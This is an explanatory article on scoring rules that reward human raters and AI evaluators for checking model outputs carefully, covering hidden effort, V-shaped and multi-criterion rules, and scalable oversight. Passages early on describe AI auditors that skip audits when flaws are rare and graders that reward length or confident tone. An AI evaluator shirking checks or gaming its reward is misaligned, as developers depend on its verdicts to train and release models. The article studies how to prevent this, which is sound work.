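# Scoring rules as a reward for careful checking by human raters and AI evaluators

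## Why graders may check carelessly, and what a scoring rule is

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster with a number based on the probability they gave an event and whether the event happened. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules around 1950 to assess weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to find out what people believe. A newer idea is to apply them to graders, the people and AI models that judge the work of other AI models. Whoever employs a grader sees the verdict but rarely sees how carefully the grader checked the work. The right reward might give graders a reason to check carefully.

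AI developers routinely use graders to pass or fail the answers and programs that a language model writes. A grader may be a contract worker with a long queue, or a second model instructed to look for mistakes. The developer uses the verdicts to train the model to produce more answers like those that passed, or to decide whether the model is fit for release. The developer's records don't show whether a grader read for ten minutes or ten seconds before passing an item.

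Nobody knows how often raters check carelessly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied annotators who compare pairs of model answers and say which one they prefer. They expect unmonitored annotators to drift into labelling at random to save effort. In their model, an annotator either reads an item properly or picks one of the two answers at random. They also cite earlier work that found noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets. That figure is a poor measure of shirking because it also includes errors from tiredness and lack of expertise. It could also be too low, since a random pick is right half the time.

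The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes the human-rater problem more broadly. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, lists limited attention among the reasons why raters put systematic error into a training signal, alongside cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. AISI assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in theory establish, even if the rater can't do so on the spot. Any reward for being right depends on that assumption. It fits a program that either works or fails much better than it fits the comparisons that Liu and colleagues study, where two annotators can legitimately prefer different answers. AISI also assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters do. In that case, a reward for care can make raters more attentive, but it can't give them expertise they lack.

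Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot efficiently judge. AISI gives the example of code that a rater cannot assess just by reading it. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish two meanings of the term: a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and a check during use that catches a model when it says something false or does something bad. Many proposals try to replace a hard judgement with an easier one. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge then states a probability for each answer. Another approach, outlined in AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, uses a series of AI models to oversee progressively more capable ones. These schemes still rely on a grader. If the debate judge only skims the arguments, training favours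 whatever persuades someone who skims, and a careless grader low in a chain of models spoils the training of those above it.

AI graders may also check carelessly, for a reason given in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's set-up, one model, the solver, produces answers and another, the auditor, either audits an answer or lets it go. The auditor gains reward for each catch and loses some for each false alarm and each audit. Auditing is therefore worthwhile only when enough answers are bad. If a catch earns 1, a false alarm loses nothing and one answer in five is bad, an audit is worthwhile only if the deduction for auditing is less than 0.2. That threshold falls as the solver improves. Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive toward a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, so the model need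 not think about rewards at all.

### The hidden-effort model

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) models this situation for students who mark one another's coursework, where the teaching staff can compare the students' marks with their own. The model applies directly to AI answers. The designer is whoever sets the reward and uses the verdicts. Suppose that 20% of the answers are flawed and that a careful check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, on flawed and sound answers alike. The model then has seven steps for each answer.

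1. **Prior.** Before reading the answer, the grader believes that it has a 20% chance of being flawed. The designer knows this base rate too.
2. **Check.** The grader either makes a careful check, which costs time, attention or computation, or skips it.
3. **Signal.** A careful check ends in an alarm or in no alarm. A grader who skips the check learns nothing.
4. **Posterior.** The grader revises its belief in the light of the signal.
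5. **Report.** The grader states a probability that the answer is flawed.
6. **Revealed answer.** The designer finds out whether the answer was flawed.
7. **Reward.** The scoring rule turns the report and the revealed answer into a payment.

The posteriors come from counting. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are flawed, and the check raises an alarm on 180 of them and misses 20. Of the 800 sound answers, it clears 720 and raises a false alarm on 80. That makes 260 alarms, so the probability of a flaw after an alarm is 180/260, or 69.2%. Of the 740 answers without an alarm, 20 are flawed, or 2.7%. Nearly a third of the alarms are false, even though the check is right 90% of the time, because sound answers outnumber flawed ones four to one.

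A grader who passes everything unread gives the right verdict 80% of the time, against 90% for the careful grader. Their accuracy is similar, but their effects on training are very different. The careful grader passes 90% of the sound answers and 10% of the flawed ones, and that gap of 80 percentage points steers the model towards sound work. The idle grader passes both at the same rate, so its verdicts give the model no reason to prefer sound work. A grader who checks half the items and flips a coin on the rest passes 70% of the sound answers and 30% of the flawed ones, which halves the gap. The result is worse if the idle grader's verdicts follow a feature that is easy to see without doing the real check, such as length or a confident tone, because training then teaches the model to be long-winded or sound confident.

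Checking takes effort, and the designer cannot observe whether the grader has done it. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) defines the grader's utility as the value of the pay minus the disutility of the effort, and the designer's as the value of good annotation minus the pay. A designer who controlled both the grader's effort and the pay could reach what economists call the first-best. In reality the designer controls only the payment formula, and the grader chooses its effort in response.

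The designer can influence the effort incentive, which is the expected reward after a careful check minus the expected reward without one. According to Li and colleagues, the grader checks carefully only if this difference outweighs the effort of checking. If that effort is equivalent to losing 5 cents, an effort incentive of 4 cents won't get the grader to check, however high the average pay.

A designer with unlimited money could get round this by multiplying every reward by a thousand. Li and colleagues rule that out by keeping the reward on each item between zero and a fixed maximum, the payment cap. The minimum matters as much as the cap, since few people would accept rating work that could leave them owing their employer money. With a cap of 1 unit per item, the designer has to choose how the payment varies between 0 and 1 so that it encourages as much checking as possible.

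The model is idealised in two ways. It allows only full effort or none, whereas a real rater can read half the answer. It also assumes that the designer learns the truth about the item after the report. A designer who could do this for every item without effort or expense would hardly need a grader, so in practice the designer learns the truth about only some items.

### Scoring rules and honest reports

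A grader believes with probability q that the answer is flawed, and reports a probability r. A scoring rule sets two rewards for every possible r, one if the answer turns out flawed and one if it turns out sound. The rule is proper if, for every q, reporting r = q gives at least as high an expected reward as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

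A scoring rule can seem fair without being proper. Suppose the designer pays the grader whatever probability it gave to the truth, so that reporting a 69.2% chance of a flaw earns 0.692 if the answer is flawed and 0.308 if it is sound. A grader who believes 69.2% and reports it can expect about 0.57, but could expect 0.69 by claiming to be certain of a flaw, so the payment rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery give the general version of this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing but improper rule.

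The quadratic rule repairs the fault. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Many authors treat it as a penalty, the squared distance between forecast and outcome. As a reward between 0 and 1 it reads

S(r, y) = 1 − (y − r)²

where y is 1 if the answer is flawed and 0 if it is sound. To see that the rule is proper, take the average over the two outcomes, weighted by the grader's own belief:

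q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r appears only in the last term on the right, which subtracts the squared distance between r and the grader's belief q. Any distance lowers the expected reward, so the best report is r = q. The table gives the expected rewards for a grader who has not checked and for one who has just had an alarm.

| Reported chance of a flaw | Expected reward if the belief is 20% | Expected reward if the belief is 69.2% |
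|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 69.2% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The other classic rule is the logarithmic rule, which Good proposed in 1952. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to the outcome: ln r if the answer is flawed, ln(1 − r) if it is sound. The expected reward is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q, so this rule is also strictly proper. But it is hard to combine with a payment cap, because a grader who reports 0% for an answer that turns out flawed receives minus infinity. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who score debating models by the probability a judge gives their answer, use logarithms in their mathematics but recommend the quadratic score in practice. A designer who still wants the logarithmic rule can restrict reports to a range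 such as 1% to 99%, then shift and shrink the rewards to fit between 0 and the cap.

Even a flat fee for every correct pass or fail is proper, though only weakly. If a report below 50% counts as a pass, the grader can never gain by reporting the wrong side of 50%, but reports of 3% and 40% earn the same, so it has no reason to report the one it believes. Gneiting and Raftery list this rule as the zero-one score. The choice among proper rules matters because they can reward the same check differently, and the rule that gives the strongest incentive is generally not a textbook one.

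### Honest and idle

Gneiting and Raftery write that the role of scoring rules in eliciting someone's judgement is to encourage the assessor "to make careful assessments and to be honest", but a rule that meets the definition of proper is guaranteed only to encourage honesty.

A grader who reads nothing believes that each answer has a 20% chance of being flawed, which is the prior. The quadratic rule is proper, which requires only that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, so the grader does best by reporting 20% on every item. It scores 0.36 on a flawed answer and 0.96 on a sound one, an average of 0.84 out of a possible 1, without doing any work.

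The idle grader is like a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery call such forecasts calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness. Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and sharpness means that the forecast probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. The idle grader is perfectly calibrated, but the designer can't use its reports to decide which answers to reject. Meteorologists usually address this with a skill score, which measures a forecaster's gain over such a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible gain. Using a skill score to set payment is a problem, however, because Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

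Under a strictly proper rule, a check that can change the grader's mind always raises its expected reward, before subtracting the effort of checking. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an honest grader with belief q expects a reward of 1 − q(1 − q). Plotted against q, this reward is a curve that bends upwards, lowest at q = 50% and highest at 0% and 100%. McCarthy showed that the curve for a proper rule never bends downwards. A careful check replaces the single belief of 20% with a 26% chance of believing 69.2% and a 74% chance of believing 2.7%. The two posteriors average out to 20%, but because the curve bends upwards, its average height at the two posteriors is greater than its height at 20%.

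A strictly proper rule can still reward checking very little. For example, a designer can pay 0.99 on every item and add one hundredth of the quadratic score. This rule is strictly proper and stays within the cap, but it gives the idle grader an average of 0.9984, so checking can add at most 0.0016. Li and colleagues point to this kind of near-constant payment to explain why they maximise the difference between the careful and the careless reward, since a high reward alone does not show that a rule encourages checking.

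Whether scoring can make graders careful therefore depends on how large the effort incentive can be under the payment cap. It also depends on what the designer has to reveal about the right answer, for how many items and how soon, and on whether real graders, both human raters and trained models, respond to the reward even roughly as assumed in the theory.

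## How strong an incentive to check a scoring rule can give

Li and colleagues treat the choice of a scoring rule as an optimisation problem in which the designer picks the rule with the largest effort incentive among the proper rules that respect the payment cap. The cost of checking does not affect the choice, because the rule with the largest incentive can also motivate the most costly checks.

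Most research on scoring rules is only about how to get forecasters to report beliefs they already hold. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, believe that Osband (1989) was the first to study scoring rules as an incentive to gather more information before reporting. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, also trace the question to Osband, and list Zermeno (2011) and Carroll (2019) among later related work.

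### A scoring rule is a menu of bets

A grader's report sets two payments, one if the answer turns out flawed and one if it turns out sound. Under the quadratic rule, reporting a 69.2% chance of a flaw earns 0.91 if the answer is flawed and 0.52 if it is sound. Each report is a bet, and the scoring rule is a menu of bets. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) uses the same equivalence in reverse. Any menu of payment contracts amounts to a proper scoring rule, because a grader who picks a contract reveals what it believes.

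The expected value of one bet, plotted against the grader's belief that the answer is flawed, is a straight line. Its height at 0% is the payment for a sound answer, and its height at 100% is the payment for a flawed one. An honest grader takes whichever bet has the highest line at its current belief, so its expected reward follows the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, which makes it a convex curve.

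On the same graph, the effort incentive is the gap at the prior between the reward curve and a straight line joining the curve's points at the two posteriors. In the running example, the quadratic rule's curve has a height of 0.974 at the posterior of 2.7% and 0.787 at the posterior of 69.2%. The line between those points has a height of 0.925 at the prior, which is the careful grader's expected reward. The curve has a height of 0.84 there, which is the idle grader's expected reward, so the effort incentive is 0.085. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) calls this gap the information gain and interprets it as a measure of how curved the reward function is.

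### Why the best rule is V-shaped

A bend in the curve adds most to the gap when it lies exactly at the prior. It adds less the further it is from the prior, and nothing outside the range between the two posteriors. The quadratic curve bends equally everywhere, so about a third of its bend lies below 2.7% or above 69.2% and adds nothing to the incentive. The payment cap limits the curve's total bend. Li and colleagues prove that the designer does best to put all of it at the prior, which makes the curve two straight lines that meet there in a V.

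With two lines, the grader chooses between two bets, which in the running example are the verdicts "flawed" and "sound". A correct "flawed" earns 1, a correct "sound" earns 0.25, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. Before the check, both bets have the same expected score, since a 20% chance of 1 and an 80% chance of 0.25 both come to 0.20. A careful grader correctly says "flawed" on 18% of all items and correctly says "sound" on 72%, so its expected score is 0.18 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.36. The effort incentive is the difference between the two expected scores, 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16.

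A flat fee of 1 for every correct verdict is also a menu of two bets, but their expected payoffs are equal at a probability of 50%, far from the prior. A grader who doesn't check earns 0.80 on average and a careful one earns 0.90, so the incentive to check is 0.10.

The table compares four rules with payments capped at 1. The logarithmic rule is rescaled to fit the cap, with reports limited to between 1% and 99%.

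| Rule | Expected reward without a check | Expected reward after a careful check | Effort incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, rescaled | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| Quadratic | 0.840 | 0.925 | 0.085 |
| 1 for each correct verdict | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| V-shaped, kink at 20% | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.160 |

If a careful check costs the grader 0.12, the grader does it only under the V-shaped rule. The other three rules also cost the designer far more, because most of the payment rewards knowledge the grader had before checking. For a check that costs a rater 5 cents, the designer needs a payment cap of about 31 cents with the V-shaped rule, 50 cents with the flat fee and 59 cents with the quadratic rule.

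Under the V-shaped rule, "flawed" means "more likely to be flawed than the average answer". A grader whose estimate of the chance that an answer is flawed has risen from 20% to 30% should say "flawed", although the answer is probably sound. A designer who rejects every answer marked "flawed" will therefore reject some good ones. The rule also gives the grader no reason to report an exact probability. Li and colleagues point out that a slight adjustment makes the rule strictly proper with almost no loss of incentive. For example, a payment of 99% of the V-shaped score plus 1% of the quadratic score rewards exact reports and still gives an incentive of 0.159.

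A grader who doesn't check has no reason to bet on "sound" rather than "flawed". If the effort of checking outweighs the 0.16 incentive, the designer may therefore receive "flawed" for every item as easily as "sound".

### The upper limit

No rule can give an incentive above 0.16 in this example. Suppose an idle grader imitates a careful one by reporting what the careful grader would report after an alarm on a random 10% of items, and what it would report without an alarm on the rest. On sound answers, the two earn the same on average, because the careful grader's check also raises an alarm on 10% of them. On flawed answers, the careful grader makes the alarm report 90% of the time and the imitator 10%. This difference of 80 percentage points affects only the one item in five that is flawed, and switching reports changes the reward by at most the cap of 1. Checking can therefore add at most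 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16.

The same argument works for any base error rate q and any check that is right with probability a on flawed and sound answers alike. The largest possible effort incentive is

cap × min(q, 1 − q) × (2a − 1)

where min(q, 1 − q) is the share of whichever kind of answer is rarer. This formula is an original calculation, not a quotation from the papers, though it agrees with the general theorem of Li and colleagues.

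The term 2a − 1 measures how much better the check is than a coin flip. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the largest incentive in the running example halves, from 0.16 to 0.08. A grader with poor judgement is therefore harder to motivate than a good one, even if both find the check equally tiring. If half of all answers were flawed, the largest incentive at 90% accuracy would be 0.40. Li and colleagues prove that the incentive on a yes/no question cannot exceed half the cap, and that it reaches this limit only when the check is perfect and half of all answers are flawed. The incentive also shrinks in proportion as flawed answers become rarer, which is a problem for a designer whose model is usually right.

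### Other limits on payment

The size of the incentive depends on how the designer limits payments. Papireddygari and Waggoner assume that the designer knows the cost of the check and wants it done for the smallest expected payment. They forbid negative payments but set no cap. The best rule is what they call a pointed polyhedral cone, which is again a V for a yes/no question.

In the running example, the cheapest contract for a check costing 0.12 pays 0.75 for a correct "flawed" and about 0.19 for a correct "sound". The careful grader earns 0.27 on average, of which 0.12 covers the check and 0.15 is what the grader could expect to earn by guessing. The designer has to pay that 0.15 because any contract that pays enough to make checking worthwhile also pays a lucky guesser. To give the same incentive, a flat fee would have to be 1.20 per correct verdict, and the designer would pay 1.08 on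 average, four times as much.

Papireddygari and Waggoner also consider an agent who acts on what it has learned. In their example, a television producer can pay for market research and then chooses between two scripts, while the company sees only whether the show is a hit. For such agents they give an efficient algorithm rather than a formula. A grader who is allowed to repair an answer as well as judge it would be in a similar position to the producer.

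Chen and Yu limit an honest grader's expected payment but not individual payments. The best rule for a known prior and a known check is then shaped like an upside-down pyramid, which for a yes/no question is a much steeper V. In the running example, the grader receives 1 for any correct verdict, loses 0.25 for a wrong "flawed" and loses 4 for a wrong "sound". This raises the effort incentive from 0.16 to 0.80. Most of the gain comes from the large fine for missing a flaw, which would be impossible if payments could not go below zero.

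### When the designer guesses the base rate wrongly

To set the V-shaped rule, the designer needs to know the prior but not the accuracy of the check. If the designer gets the prior wrong, the two bets are not worth the same before the check, and an idle grader can profit by always taking the better one. The table shows the effect in the running example, where the true base error rate is 20%. A correct "flawed" earns 1 or, where the guess is 50%, the same as a correct "sound".

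| Designer's guess | Payment for a correct "sound" | Expected reward without a check | Expected reward after a careful check | Effort incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Li and Libgober say the loss occurs because shifting the kink raises the idle grader's payoff more than the careful grader's. For example, with a guess of 30%, the idle grader gains 0.14 and the careful grader gains 0.13.

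Guessing the base error rate too low weakens the incentive much more than guessing it too high. A guess of 10% loses almost two thirds of the incentive, while a guess of 30%, just as far off, loses less than a tenth. If the grader needs an incentive of at least 0.12 to do the check, they will do it as long as the guess lies between about 16% and 43%. A designer who is unsure of the base error rate in a case like this should therefore guess high.

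A designer can also know the average error rate exactly and still have the wrong prior for individual items. Suppose a third of the answers are to hard questions, and half of those are flawed. The rest are to easy questions, and only 5% of those are flawed. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the grader can see at a glance which kind of question it has. On hard questions, the V-shaped rule built for 20% gives an incentive of only 0.06, against 0.16 for the quadratic rule and 0.40 for the flat fee. On easy questions, the V-shaped rule gives 0.02, the quadratic rule 0.01 and the flat fee nothing. A designer who can also tell hard questions from easy ones should set a separate rule for each.

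### Rules for an unknown prior

The quadratic rule needs no prior, but it can give a weaker incentive than a rule chosen for a particular prior and check. Li and colleagues show that, with a cap of 1, if the best rule for that prior and check gives an incentive of c, the quadratic rule gives at least c², and exactly c² in the worst case. The worst case is a check that moves the grader's belief only slightly. For example, if a check moves the grader from 50% to either 34% or 66%, the V-shaped rule gives an incentive of 0.16 and the quadratic rule gives 0.026. The quadratic rule does much better in the running example because an alarm there moves the grader's belief a lot.

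Other rules that ignore the prior have the same problem. Li and colleagues show that none of them can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best among them. A factor of 32 is still a large gap for someone on a budget, but the result does mean that the weakness comes mainly from not knowing the prior.

Chen and Yu study an intermediate case, in which the designer has a list of possible combinations of prior and check. Their example is a teacher who wants every student to grade assignments carefully, although the students differ in what they know and what they can learn from a check. The teacher wants the rule whose smallest incentive across the list is as large as possible. For a finite list, Chen and Yu give an efficient way to compute this rule. Its reward curve consists of straight segments, so the grader chooses from a short menu of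 bets, which may have more than two entries.

Chen and Yu also consider evidence that comes in ever smaller pieces. A small piece of evidence barely moves the grader's belief, so its value depends on how sharply the curve bends at that belief. A V-shaped curve bends only at its kink, so a grader whose belief is elsewhere earns nothing from a small piece of evidence. The quadratic curve bends equally at every belief, so a small piece of evidence always has some value. They prove that in this setting the quadratic rule is the best of all smooth rules if the designer judges each rule by its worst case.

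### When care comes in small amounts

Many checks can be done more or less thoroughly. For example, a grader might repeatedly run a program that fails only some of the time to estimate how often it fails. Each further run makes the estimate more precise and uses more computation. Neyman and colleagues study this problem with a biased coin. At first, the expert knows only that every bias is equally likely. It can flip the coin as often as it likes today, at a cost of c per flip, and must report the probability of heads tomorrow. After n flips with k heads, the expert's estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

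Noarov (2020) explains in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* that larger payments lead to more precision under any proper rule, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues rescale every rule so that the average expected reward is 0 for an expert who never flips the coin and 1 for an expert who knows its bias exactly.

They then work out when the expert stops. Write R(x) for the expected reward of an honest expert with belief x, and R″(x) for how sharply that curve bends. When the bias is x, the flip after the nth adds about x(1 − x)R″(x)/(2n²) to the expected reward. The expert stops when this falls to c, which happens after about √(x(1 − x)R″(x)/(2c)) flips. The typical error of an estimate from n flips is proportional to √(x(1 − x)/n). Putting these together and averaging over all biases gives the quantity that Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index:

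Ind = ∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/R″(x)]^(1/4) dx

For a small cost c, the expert's average error is about 0.95 × c^(1/4) × Ind, where Ind is the scoring rule's index, so a lower index means a more precise report. The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the quadratic rule and 0.296 for the spherical rule. Neyman and colleagues also find the best possible rule, whose index is 0.253. Their formula holds exactly only as c approaches zero, but they report that simulations with larger costs gave qualitatively the same results.

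These seemingly small differences in error correspond to much larger differences in payment. Because the error depends on the fourth root of the cost, the designer must pay 16 times as much to halve the error. Likewise, a designer using the quadratic rule would have to pay nearly 50% more to match the precision of the best rule.

The quadratic rule does worse because it motivates too little work on lopsided coins. If each flip costs one ten-thousandth of the average payment to a perfect expert, the quadratic rule gets about 170 flips of a fair coin but only about 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The logarithmic rule gets about 160 flips of either. Its curve bends more sharply near 0% and 100%, which exactly offsets how little one more flip can move a belief there. Using a different argument, Chen and Yu similarly prove that the logarithmic rule is the best smooth rule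 in the worst case when the grader learns by counting successes and failures.

Neither result limits how low an individual payment can go. The best rule that Neyman and colleagues found, like the logarithmic rule, has an unlimited penalty for a confident mistake. With a payment cap of 1 and a single careful check, the rescaled logarithmic rule gave the weakest incentive of the four rules in the first table. A designer who has to cap payments therefore can't rely on the logarithmic rule's good ranking in these two results.

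### When evidence arrives over time

A grader reading a long proof keeps revising its belief and must decide at every point whether to continue. Li and Libgober model this situation. In each period the agent can spend effort searching and may find a telling piece of evidence, which they compare to a red flag in a company's accounts. Finding nothing is also informative, so the agent's belief gradually shifts. The designer sees neither the search nor the evidence and wants the agent to keep searching for as long as possible.

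The best kink for a V-shaped rule is at the grader's current belief, but that belief changes as the grader reads. Suppose that each section of a flawed proof has a 30% chance of containing a suspicious passage, and each section of a sound proof has a 5% chance. The grader starts with a 20% belief that the proof is flawed. After three sections with nothing suspicious, that belief has fallen to 9%. With the kink at 20%, reading the first section adds 0.050 to the expected reward, but reading the fourth adds only 0.016. A kink at 9% would raise the gain from reading the fourth section to 0.023. However, the grader would then have no reason to read the first section on its own, because it would bet on "flawed" whatever it found there.

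A single rule for the whole task has to balance early incentives against later ones. Li and Libgober show that the best kink may therefore lie away from the prior. The best rule may also not be V-shaped. It can include a third bet that pays something whether the answer is flawed or sound, for a grader who finds ambiguous evidence and ends up with a middling belief. This bet weakens the incentive to search when the grader might take it, but the prospect of it makes the task more attractive when the grader is deciding whether to begin.

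The designer could instead let the grader report at any time and change the available payments as the work goes on. Li and Libgober show that the payments for a grader who has found nothing should stay level or fall over time. If the available payments rose to keep the grader interested, the grader could stop working, wait for a better offer, and then pretend to have just found something.

They also identify three cases in which one report at the end works as well as this extra machinery. In the first, finding nothing leaves the agent's belief unchanged. In the second, any evidence found settles the question. In the third, only one kind of evidence can turn up. Reading a proof for suspicious passages belongs to the third case, so a designer could use an ordinary scoring rule there, though perhaps with more than two bets.

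Letting the agent report at any time, rather than only at the end, can help when the evidence is inconclusive and can point either way, and the agent's belief drifts slowly while no evidence arrives. Li and Libgober give a numerical example with ten periods and a maximum reward of 1. A rule with one final report can keep the agent searching for all ten periods only if each period costs less than about 0.041. If the agent can report at any time, it keeps searching at costs of up to 0.049 per period.

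## Scoring a review that covers many points or is written in prose

Most reviews cover more than one question. A grader who checks a proof by induction may have to say whether it has a base case, whether the induction step holds and whether the result is stated correctly. The V-shaped rule gives the best payments for a single yes/no question, but with several questions the designer has to share one payment cap among them.

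### Why adding up separate scores gives a weak incentive

The obvious method is to score each criterion separately and add up the scores. With three criteria, each can then contribute at most a third of the cap. Suppose that each criterion independently has a 20% chance of a flaw, and that a careful check of any one is right 90% of the time. The effort incentive is 0.16 if the whole cap applies to one criterion, but only 0.053 if a third of it does. A grader who checks all three criteria therefore does three times the work for the same total gain of 0.16.

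Adding separate scores wastes most of the cap when a grader is unlikely to settle any given criterion. Li and colleagues give an example with n criteria, where reading the answer settles each one with probability 1/n and otherwise reveals nothing about it. If each criterion is equally likely beforehand to be flawed or sound, adding separate scores gives an incentive of 0.05 for ten criteria and 0.005 for a hundred. In both cases the grader settles at least one criterion more than 60% of the time, and a rule that gives the full reward for one finding provides an incentive of about 0.32. They prove that, in the worst case, the loss from adding scores grows in proportion to the number of criteria.

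### Scoring only the most surprising criterion

The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is the max-over-separate rule, which pays the grader for one criterion only:

1. The designer sets a V-shaped rule for each criterion, using the whole cap each time, and adjusts the payments so that an idle grader expects 0.5 on every criterion. If the prior chance of a flaw is 20%, "flawed" pays 1 if right and 0.375 if wrong, and "sound" pays 0.625 if right and 0 if wrong.
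2. The grader reads the answer and reports a probability for each criterion.
3. The designer works out what the grader should expect to earn on each criterion, given those reports.
4. The designer pays the grader for the criterion with the highest expected score and ignores the rest.

For a criterion with prior μ and reported belief r, the expected score is

1/2 + |r − μ| / (2 × max(μ, 1 − μ))

The rule therefore picks the criterion on which the grader's belief has moved furthest from the prior, adjusted for how lopsided the prior was. The table shows an example.

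| Possible flaw | Prior | Belief after reading | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 50% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Unsupported claim | 20% | 69.2% | 0.81 |
| Invented citation | 5% | 2% | 0.52 |

Here the grader earns 1 if the answer contains an unsupported claim and 0.375 if it doesn't. Reporting honestly is the grader's best strategy because the designer picks the criterion that the grader would have picked. The designer can also ask the grader to name one criterion and give a probability for it, which Li and colleagues call a choose-and-report rule. Picking the criterion at random would not work, because the expected reward would again be the average of the separate scores.

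Li and colleagues prove that the best max-over-separate rule gives at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, even if flaws tend to occur together. It gives the largest possible incentive when the grader's beliefs after checking are spread symmetrically around the prior. The designer needs to know only the priors, and an error of one percentage point in each prior lowers the incentive by at most 0.03. With three criteria that each have a 20% chance of a flaw, the rule gives an incentive of 0.23 for checking all three, while adding separate scores gives 0.16.

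Li and colleagues suggest that in peer grading the criteria can be common mistakes, such as "missing base case". The rule then rewards students more for spotting the rarer ones. A student who is 60% sure that a submission contains a mistake expects a score of 0.60 if half of all submissions contain it, 0.75 if a fifth do and 0.79 if one in twenty does. Confirming that a rare mistake is absent earns barely more than doing nothing.

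### When the grader can skip criteria

The max-over-separate rule assumes that the grader either checks everything or checks nothing. If the grader can skip criteria, the first check in the three-criterion example adds 0.16 to the expected reward under this rule, the second adds 0.038 and the third 0.028. If the separate scores are added instead, each check adds 0.053. In this example, a grader who has found one likely flaw has no reason to look for another under the max-over-separate rule.

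*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies two families of scoring rules for a grader who chooses which criteria to check. In the model, each criterion is equally likely to be flawed or sound before any check. A check has a cost c and reveals which it is with probability p. Otherwise, the grader learns nothing about that criterion.

A truncated separate rule adds up the scores for each criterion, which together can exceed the cap, and then cuts off the total at zero and at the cap. With three criteria and a cap of 1, for example, the grader might start at 0.5, gain 0.25 for each right verdict, lose 0.25 for each wrong one, and gain or lose nothing for "don't know". Such a rule is not always proper, because once a grader's total can't fall any lower, a wrong guess doesn't reduce its score. Hartline and colleagues prevent this by giving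 a grader who answers "don't know" on every criterion exactly half the cap. A grader with some right verdicts is then closer to the cap than to zero, so guessing the rest can't raise its expected reward.

A threshold rule sets a target number of right verdicts. The grader earns the full cap for reaching the target with no wrong verdicts, and nothing if any verdict is wrong. If it falls short and answers "don't know" on the rest, it earns half the cap for one missing verdict, a quarter for two, and so on. These fractions equal the grader's chance of guessing the missing verdicts correctly, which makes the rule proper. With a target of one, the threshold rule is the same as the max-over-separate rule for evenly balanced criteria.

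The table gives the highest cost per check at which the grader will still check all three criteria when payment is capped at 1. The figures are original calculations from the rules' definitions. The truncated rule is the one in the example above.

| Rule | Checks settle 10% of criteria | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, added | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.150 |
| Truncated separate | 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
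| Threshold, target of one | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| Threshold, target of two | 0.027 | 0.156 | 0.083 |
| Threshold, target of three | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.244 |

A target of one is best when checks rarely settle anything, since the grader will probably need all three checks to find anything. If checks nearly always succeed, the best target is three, because a grader who skips a criterion has to guess it.

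The truncated rule never comes first in the table because it is meant for long lists, where the number of findings is more predictable. Suppose there are 100 criteria and each check settles its criterion 10% of the time. A diligent grader will settle about ten criteria and almost never more than 20. The designer can therefore award 1/40 of the cap per finding, instead of the 1/200 possible with simple addition, which makes the incentive about five times as large. A target of one would give the grader almost no reason to make the hundredth check.

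Hartline and colleagues use the truncated rule when checks take little effort relative to their chance of settling something. Otherwise, they mostly use a target of one. They prove that the better of the two rules gives the designer at least 1/1091 of the value of the best possible rule, or 1/561 if the grader decides after each check whether to continue. These fractions are too small to help predict how well a rule will do in practice, but they show that the loss stays bounded however long the list gets.

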